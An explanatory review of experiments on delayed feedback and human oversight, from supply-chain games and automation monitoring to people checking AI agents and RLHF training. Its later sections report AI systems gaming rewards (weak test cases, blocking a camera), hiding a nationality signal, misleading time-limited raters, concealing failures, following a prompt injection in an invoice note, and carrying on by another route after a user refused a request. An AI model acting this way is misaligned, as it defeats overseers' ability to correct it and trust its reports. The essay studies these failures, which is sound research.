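Later experiments removed some of these other explanations. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all participants how demand would vary, but orders still swung more widely further up the chain. In *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman analysed games in which consumers bought exactly four cases every week and all the players knew it, and orders still oscillated. Oscillation doesn't require other players either. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) describes an experiment in which each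 participant made investment decisions alone, with full information and no time limit. Participants still forgot investments they had started but not yet received, and produced large cycles.

Some evidence suggests that people are more careful than this. Players in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* also ignored the beer they had ordered but not yet received, but they limited how much they changed their orders at once and aimed to hold more stock than they needed. This is more stable than ordering in proportion to the shortage. Their approach roughly matched the small correction that follows from the equations, though they still spent more than necessary.

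### Fires that grow while help is on its way

Unlike a stock of beer, which stays roughly the same until somebody acts, a fire spreads on its own. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder used a simulation in which the participant is a fire chief who sends eight firefighting units around a map of forest. Brehmer had earlier used the same simulation to compare several kinds of delay. People coped fairly well with the units' travel time and quickly learned to send many units at once. They had considerable trouble when units waited before carrying out an order or reported back late.

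Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people can see a unit travelling across the map but have to infer the other delays. This would also fit the T-shirt experiment, where delay did less harm if part of the response was visible immediately. A late report is a particular problem because the chief may send more help to a fire that is already out.

Their own experiments examined travel time more closely. Ten students fought 28 fires each and could move their units before a fire began. They spread the units across the map, and the fire reached their base in 2 of 280 games. In a second experiment, 40 students fought 20 fires each but could not move their units until a fire started. They lost the base in 84 of 800 games, about 11%. The second simulation also ran faster and put a price on each action, so the ban on early movement may not explain the whole difference. Still, the students in the first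 experiment found a sensible way to shorten the delay without having to calculate it.

In the second experiment, students sent as many units to nearby fires that needed one as to distant fires that needed four. Even the most successful students did not distinguish between the two, but they sent more units sooner. Overreacting like this was ruinous with beer orders, but with fires it mostly wasted units. An extra unit can do no more than help put the fire out, whereas an extra order of beer turns a shortage into a surplus. Strong corrections are therefore safer when the error grows by itself and the correction cannot push it past zero.

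### Moving and then waiting

Remote manipulation gives the most encouraging evidence that people can adapt to delayed feedback. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to know whether someone could operate a mechanical arm from so far away that signals arrived late. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple task took with different delays. In some circumstances, they could predict the time from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

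Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended this to more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being asked. They made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one. Ferrell could accurately predict their times from their performance without a delay, because each stop added a predictable wait. For example, a task that takes 20 seconds without a delay should take about 35 seconds if the operator stops five times to wait out a three-second delay.

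Move-and-wait prevents the mistake the beer players made, because the operator never corrects the same error twice. The delay then slows the operator down instead of making them less accurate. But the strategy works only if nothing important happens during the wait. It suits a mechanical arm, which stays where the operator left it, but not a car steered from a distance, because the driver can't stop after every turn of the wheel, or the fire simulation, where the forest kept burning. In *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure*, where participants controlled a simulated scuba diver continuously, late information and late physical responses both had significant effects.

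### From direct control to oversight

Participants in these experiments controlled the process themselves, whereas an overseer usually watches something else control it. Waiting is therefore riskier for an overseer. If the clerk changes the refund rule and waits two days to see whether the change worked, the program keeps paying refunds while she waits, and a wrong change could cost the shop another $2,000. She can safely wait for the result, as the operators of the mechanical arm did, only if she can hold the refunds on discounted goods until then.

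The system may also be correcting itself. Suppose a program has detected that it is overpaying and has started to lower its refunds, but the clerk sees only yesterday's figures and lowers the refunds as well. Customers will then get too little. Players in the beer game likewise reacted to other people's reactions. But no player supervised another, and nobody could tell a supplier to stop, so the size of the losses in the game is a poor guide to what an overseer should expect.

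Overcorrection is mainly a risk with settings that people adjust by degrees, such as a spending limit or an alarm threshold, rather than with faulty rules that they replace. Repeating an instruction can cause a similar problem. If a clerk tells an AI agent to send a customer a missing $20, sees no payment and repeats the instruction, the clerk may find the next day that the agent has sent $40.

Unlike most overseers, the participants also knew their target, had little else to do, and mostly received accurate information. These experiments therefore show how well people judge and correct an error they can already see. An overseer first has to notice the error, often after hours in which nothing has gone wrong and their attention has begun to fade.

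## Experiments on people who watch over automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes even an overseer with full authority likely to miss a fault or respond late. She pointed out that designers automate what they can, which leaves people mostly to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for rare faults, and someone who only watches gradually loses the skill needed to take over.

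Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The clerk who checks a refund log every morning could initial every row and still miss the overpayments.

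A computer that decides faster than a person and takes more into account is even harder to oversee. Nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules, so the overseer can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see how an overseer could use the same judgement to tell which of its decisions to reject.

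Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced plant operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target, as players of the beer game did with their stock. Bainbridge argued that an expert who spends a long time monitoring may become a beginner again. Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action and can't easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

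An operator who takes over suddenly also knows little about the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring must either act at once on very little information or take time to find out more. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until the problem was beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

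Bainbridge drew on studies of attention and of plant operators. Later experiments measured how much worse monitors perform than people who have been in control throughout, which Bainbridge had not done.

### Taking over when automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helped with the decisions or made them itself. They varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed, the harm came through delay. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do because they first had to work out what was going on. Keeping some control over the decisions helped to preserve that understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the problem was the change from working with information to passively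 receiving it.

The same pattern appears across different kinds of automation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. The more the automation did, the better people and machines performed together in normal operation, but the worse people performed when the automation failed. These disadvantages were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to help choose the action. More automation could therefore make unintended outcomes rarer but larger, because failures last longer when people recover slowly.

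Drivers can fail to intervene even while looking at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people on a test track supervise a car that drove itself very reliably, though not perfectly. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

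Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers need to see the hazard and also understand that they have to act. In the feedback loop, the sign of the hazard appeared and the driver looked at it, but misjudged what it required. A company that checked only whether its overseers were watching the screen would miss this problem.

### Faults that seldom occur

An overseer's detection rate can also depend on how often there is something to find, since people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

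If a clerk reviews at fixed intervals, a fall in her detection rate from 93% to 70% would lengthen the average time to detection by about 60%. Making the refund program more reliable could therefore mean that she takes longer to catch each remaining fault. The program would probably still do less harm overall, because faults would be much rarer.

This matters for interpreting the recent experiments with AI agents, in which roughly 40% to 65% of the work that participants judged was faulty. Few people would keep using an agent that made so many mistakes. The participants had good reason to be suspicious, so overseers in ordinary use may well miss more mistakes than the participants did.

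### Overseeing a coding agent

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* examined how people check an agent's work and where their checks fail. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

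Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and usable results. The table shows the number of these tasks in which participants reached each stage. Participants fixed two of the defects without going through all the earlier stages.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
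| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Almost all participants checked something, but in about a third of the tasks their checks were generic. For instance, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code without saying what might be wrong with it.

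Even a relevant test could miss the defect. One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. The code would have passed a test with a cancelled charge. Charging a customer and refunding the same amount would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants missed 43 defects. In 34 cases they never produced any evidence of the defect, in five they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A better correction tool would therefore have helped with very few of the misses.

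Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. An organisation that asked for a second review only when the first reviewer felt unsure would overlook most of these failures.

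The participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. They may have felt more thorough only because they had found something. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

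Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognising defects. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement suggests that people can get better at oversight quickly when they find out what they missed, though practice may also have contributed, and one participant became more careful after suspecting a trap.

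More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But the pattern fits Bainbridge's view that a monitor needs to understand the work.

The researchers planted the defects, and some were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so the overall rate of 39% is not a general measure of how well people oversee agents. Still, professional developers take some of the same shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers described treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

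### Reading an agent's account of its work

Most agents leave a record of their steps, which an overseer can read to see how the agent reached its result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works for an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology company first gave the agent three tasks and supervised it, and they could edit its plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes.

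In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the basket. The participant believed the log, although the browser on the screen showed only two items.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each requirement to the relevant steps. Another 12 employees used either this interface or the ordinary record to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

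The new interface made feedback faster but not noticeably stronger. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the difference was too small and uncertain to count as an improvement. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6, so they had less reason to look again.

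Green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. They came from the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick beside it. The study had 12 participants, so the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. But people in earlier tests of the design also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This suggests that a tidy account can persuade overseers without helping them find the fault.

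### Approving an agent's actions

Feedback that comes before an action can still be weak. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user tells it to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone does not reveal the problem.

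Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which were unsafe.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
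| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers given a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information helped, but reviewers who had every relevant fact in a log still approved a third of the unsafe requests. The last arrangement combined those facts into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file made from the full invoice data. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests with this statement than with the log, though chance could explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues did not fix their analysis in advance, and they describe their results as exploratory.

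Reviewers with full logs made better decisions but took longer. At these speeds, 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 64 minutes with full logs. Reviewers with the log also reported a much heavier workload. An overseer under pressure could easily save time by ignoring most of the log, which would bring back the weakness the log was supposed to remove.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives little support to the idea that people will think harder about each request if they are asked for approval less often. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven.

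Another group first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the system to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

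These people had the authority to refuse, and the system asked them in time to do so. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, because the group that answered fewer requests approved more of the overreach. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's two designs differed in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

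Fatigue may matter more over weeks of use. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. One refused several requests, but the agent then carried on by another route, and the user could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Because these are self-reports, they can't show how much harm resulted, but they suggest that people may approve requests out of habit or to get on with the work.

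Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent in a study of 48 people on live websites. Strategies in which people dealt with a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to correct such actions nearly as much once the actions were visible. Chen and colleagues suggest that, to intervene, people need to recognise when their judgement is needed as well as have the controls. Victor's drivers had a similar difficulty, since they had their hands on the wheel and were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it.

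### The claim that oversight weakens the overseer

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to agents get less practice at it, lose track of what the agents are doing, and start to accept results because of signs such as fluent writing. By the time a serious fault occurs, they may be less able to catch it than when they began.

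Three kinds of decline can look alike from outside. Someone whose attention has faded after an hour may recover after a break. Someone who doesn't know what the agent has been doing can catch up by reading, though this adds to the delay. Lost skill takes longer to rebuild, and a person who has always relied on an agent may never have learned the skill.

The evidence for these kinds of decline varies in strength. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of automation research finding that passive monitoring leaves people less aware of what is happening. For lost skill and weaker critical thinking, they cite studies of people who use AI to do a task rather than oversee it. One study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people weren't looking for another system's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. They also cite developers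 who describe feeling distant from the code they review. Reviewing code is much closer to oversight, but it's unclear from these accounts whether the cause is lost skill, boredom or lack of time.

A direct test would measure how well overseers catch planted faults before and after several months of supervising an agent, using faults of equal difficulty each time. A comparison group would keep doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues present no such study, so their central claim is a reasonable extrapolation from related findings.

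*Looks Fine to Me* only partly supports the claim. Advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did, so people who lose programming skill might fix fewer of them. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who seldom did. That comparison involved only 36 people at one point in time, so it could have missed a slow decline. Participants also improved between rounds, which is the opposite of what one would expect if overseeing an agent always made people worse at it.

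Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the people who use them.

Adaptation also depends on people finding out about their mistakes. The programmers in the experiment saw their results after three tasks, but a clerk who misses an overpayment may never hear of it. Each day without a reported error will then make her checks seem good enough. Feedback about what they missed may largely determine whether overseers get better or worse with experience.

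The argument is most speculative about training. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems further. If a tired overseer approves a confident summary without reading the details, training may reward the system for writing more such summaries, which would make the next fault harder to notice. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but do not measure it. They cite work in which agents concealed their failures, but that work doesn't establish that the agents learned to do so from tired overseers.

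### When human intervention makes automation worse

People who oversee automation also reject correct work, so a good enough automated system might do better without them. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

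This is a serious objection to having a person confirm every decision of a system that is usually right. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe, and that reviewers with a full log approve safe and unsafe requests at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured in their experiment. The reviewers would stop about seven unsafe requests but also refuse about 124 safe ones, so they would be correct 87% of the time, compared with 99% if every request were approved.

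But accuracy gives all these mistakes equal weight, even though their consequences may be very different. If a refusal delays the user by a minute and an unsafe request leaks data that nobody can recover, the reviewers may prevent much harm despite making many more mistakes. If each refusal holds up urgent medical treatment, they may do more harm than good. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined measured average performance on a task, so they provide little evidence about the size of rare failures. Real reviewers would probably also behave differently from those in this calculation. Wolfe's results suggest that people who seldom see an unsafe request would miss more of them.

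Later experiments with agents do not settle whether people or programs are better reviewers. In Yan's study, a third group used a system in which a model reviewed each action. That system blocked about 54% of the overreaching actions. People blocked slightly more (60%) when they decided on every action and clearly fewer (40%) when they set rules first.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that tracked where an agent's files had come from. It detected 89% of 120 cases in which the next action would break the user's rules. Human reviewers using the best of the four presentations refused 76% of unsafe requests. The test cases differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but software may well be better than people at following data through a long series of steps. However, the software can only enforce restrictions that somebody has stated, while a person may notice that an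 action is unwise even though no rule forbids it.

An automatic reviewer adds little if it runs on a model similar to the agent's and the same misleading document leads both into error. A person may still catch that error, even if they make more errors overall than the reviewer.

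## Experiments on training AI systems with human feedback

A clerk who wrongly approves a refund makes one mistake, but if a developer uses her approval to train an AI system, that mistake can affect every later refund of that kind, because training changes the system's behaviour wherever people use it. Suppose raters overlook a fault that arises in one request out of 1,000, and training leaves it in place. A system that handles two million requests a month will then make 2,000 errors a month until the developer notices the pattern, collects better feedback, trains a new version and releases it. The feedback delay includes the time all these steps take.

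### How ratings become behaviour

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) compares several forms of feedback on a language model's answers. A single score is easy to use in training, but people find it hard to reduce a complex answer to one number, and their scores vary. Rankings are easier to collect. Neither explains what is wrong with an answer. A written comment can, but it is harder to turn into something a developer can optimise.

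Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on rankings. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. The scores typically follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

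If people prefer each of two answers half the time, the reward model gives them equal scores. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, it scores one point higher than the other, and at 88% it scores two points higher. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the reward model will tend to add a point for confidence. Training may then make the system sound more confident, even on subjects no rater saw. The reward model is a proxy objective, so the theorem about fixed, incomplete goals is a reason to worry about optimising it without limit.

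### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

When a system solves a problem in many steps, people can judge each step or only the final result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. For feedback on results, they had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For feedback on steps, they trained it to imitate solutions that people had written out in full. In some tests, they used a reward model trained on final answers to choose among 96 new solutions.

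| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written-out solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written-out solutions, reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Without the reward model, training on final answers and training on full solutions produced almost the same share of wrong answers, although final answers take far less work to supply. But out of 1,000 problems, the model trained on final answers would give about 150 correct answers with faulty reasoning, compared with about 90 for the model trained on full solutions. One solution from the model trained on final answers included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The figures for reasoning are uncertain because each comes from only 200 problems and raters often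 disagreed about what counted as an error.

The reward model was trained only on final answers, but it agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this finding may not hold outside maths. In maths, a bad step seldom leads to a right answer, but in other work bad behaviour can improve the measured result, such as when a system manipulates its users and they report more satisfaction.

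*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on results. Taking the most common answer gave a correct answer for 69.6%.

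However, the training set for step feedback concentrated on convincing wrong solutions, while the one for result feedback was about ten times larger. Because of these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using their best reward model in place of human raters. Step feedback worked better than result feedback at every training set size.

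Neither experiment made feedback arrive sooner. Lightman's raters marked finished solutions and stopped at the first mistake. Their step feedback was stronger than feedback on the result because it gave the reward model the location of that mistake. The experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In theory, enough feedback on results can make up for the lack of feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total scores is not fundamentally harder than learning from a score for each step, apart from a factor that grows moderately with the number of steps. Similarly, a shopper could work out the price of each item from many receipts that show only the total.

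The amount of data may still be a problem. Their limit on the error grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If everything else stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many examples to keep the same guarantee, and one with ten times as many steps needs a thousand times as many. In practice, fewer may be enough. The examples must also have correct totals and cover the actions that the trained system will take, since nobody can work out the value of an action that appears in no example.

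Feedback on individual steps is harder to give for AI agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A reward model that judges steps can also be exploited, as can one that judges results. The paper proposes automatic checks based on the kind of input and output each operation declares. Such a check could confirm that a refund is an amount in dollars, but it wouldn't by itself establish that the shop owes the customer that amount.

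### Approving a step before its outcome is known

Even with feedback on every step, a system can learn to cheat if success at a later step also rewards an earlier one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that prevents this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on the total reward from that point onwards. MONA trains each step only on its own reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens afterwards does not change that reward.

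In one experiment, a language model received a programming request, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the test cases on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those test cases it passed.

Suppose the model is asked for a program that recognises prime numbers. It could write ten test cases that all use prime numbers, so the correct answer is always "yes". These test cases are correct and earn 1 point. A program that returns "yes" for every input passes them all and earns another point, for a total of 2. If the model writes ten varied test cases instead, they also earn 1 point, but its program might pass only seven and earn 0.7, for a total of 1.7.

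Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the total reward, so the useless test cases score 0.3 points more than the varied ones. Under MONA, both sets earn 1 point, so the model gains nothing by making the next step easier. The model still gains by writing a good program, because a program that always outputs "yes" would fail many of the varied test cases.

Farquhar and colleagues trained models ten times each with ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, using the same scores for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to simple test cases and higher measured scores, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA's programs scored lower in training but did better on the separate tests, without the overseer having to notice the cheating. However, MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a program that recognises each test case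 and returns the expected answer.

In another test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries described some applicants in a more negative tone, and the decisions still depended on nationality. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality. The hidden signal also appeared when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, so the penalty can't explain it.

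The hidden signal returned under MONA when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the summary according to the result, rather than whether the summary looked good. This is relevant to another result by Jia and colleagues, who prove that one can score a step by how much it improves the expected final result. Their proof assumes that the final score is right. If the score rewards discrimination, steps that help the system discriminate will also score well.

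The overseer in MONA can be slow. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an approval could involve an entire research project, because training can wait for it. But the overseer must be able to predict which steps are useful, and a system trained this way will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, and because monitoring could still catch most cheating, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

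*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, examines what happens when the overseer is less reliable. It uses a third test from the original work, in which a simulated agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a simple model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

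The results don't show that that version is safe because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most versions only once. Longer training could make the agent more useful or bring the cheating back.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model copies people's judgement imperfectly, and training can push a system to exploit the imperfections. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model against these models, and checked the results with the gold model.

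The copy's score continued to rise, while the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. According to this formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At twice that distance, the system has lost 39% of its peak gain in quality, and at 2.7 times that distance, it is no better than before training.

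For a fixed amount of data, α stayed the same across reward models of different sizes and β changed smoothly, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would go. With a smaller β, the gold score peaks later and higher. If α is 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak by 32%.

A reward model, which copies human judgments, can mislead training in at least two ways. First, the answers it scores highest tend to be ones it overrates. If it scores 100 equally good answers with random errors, the highest score will on average be too high by about 2.5 times the typical error. Second, it may learn a pattern that holds only for the answers people compared. Raters might prefer 200-word answers to 50-word ones, and the reward model might then score a 2,000-word answer even higher.

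*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a system directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for true quality, and the same formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

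It is less clear how much feedback a developer needs for a given amount of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but identified no explicit law for its effect. It adds that later researchers often take the reward model as given, without asking how much further training its data can support.

### Raters who are easy to mislead

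The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, but human raters can be wrong, and even a perfect copy of their judgement would then reward wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who had limited time to evaluate a model's work. They found that training the model on human feedback made it more likely to mislead these evaluators.

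When raters have a time limit, checking slowly makes their judgements less accurate. If a rater has five minutes to check a program that needs twenty, the reward depends on how the program looks after five minutes. Training can raise that reward by improving the program or by making its faults harder to find. More time would probably help, and AI assistance might too, but each judgement would then cost more.

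Raters could also wait to give feedback until they have seen what an answer leads to. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a simulated outcome first. This should make it harder for a system to win approval by telling people what they want to hear. But Farquhar and colleagues object that it would again reward a system for earlier steps that set up a misleading outcome, as happened with the loan summaries. Waiting therefore helps when the outcome reveals the truth about an answer, but it does harm if the system can manipulate what raters see.

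### Training on tired approvals

The raters in such studies know that their job is to evaluate. Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop that starts with ordinary users instead. When these users are tired, they approve an agent's reports without checking them, and their approvals may train the agent to write reports that are even easier to approve this way.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake. If its report admits the mistake, an overseer, whether alert or tired, approves the work 10% of the time. If the report is smooth and omits the mistake, an alert overseer approves 20% of the time and a tired one 60%. Training on the alert overseer's approvals favors the smooth report by 10 percentage points, and training on the tired overseer's favors it by 50.

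This can happen unintentionally. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it can occur whenever developers measure approval but want actions that are correct and properly checked. Yan's participants, for example, approved many actions that went beyond what the user asked for. A developer who treated those approved actions as good examples would train the agent to overreach.

The available evidence covers only parts of this loop. In experiments on approval, people let many unsafe actions through, and Wen and colleagues found that training a system on people's judgements can make people easier to mislead. Neither kind of study establishes that approvals from tired overseers change a system in ways that make its next overseers less careful.

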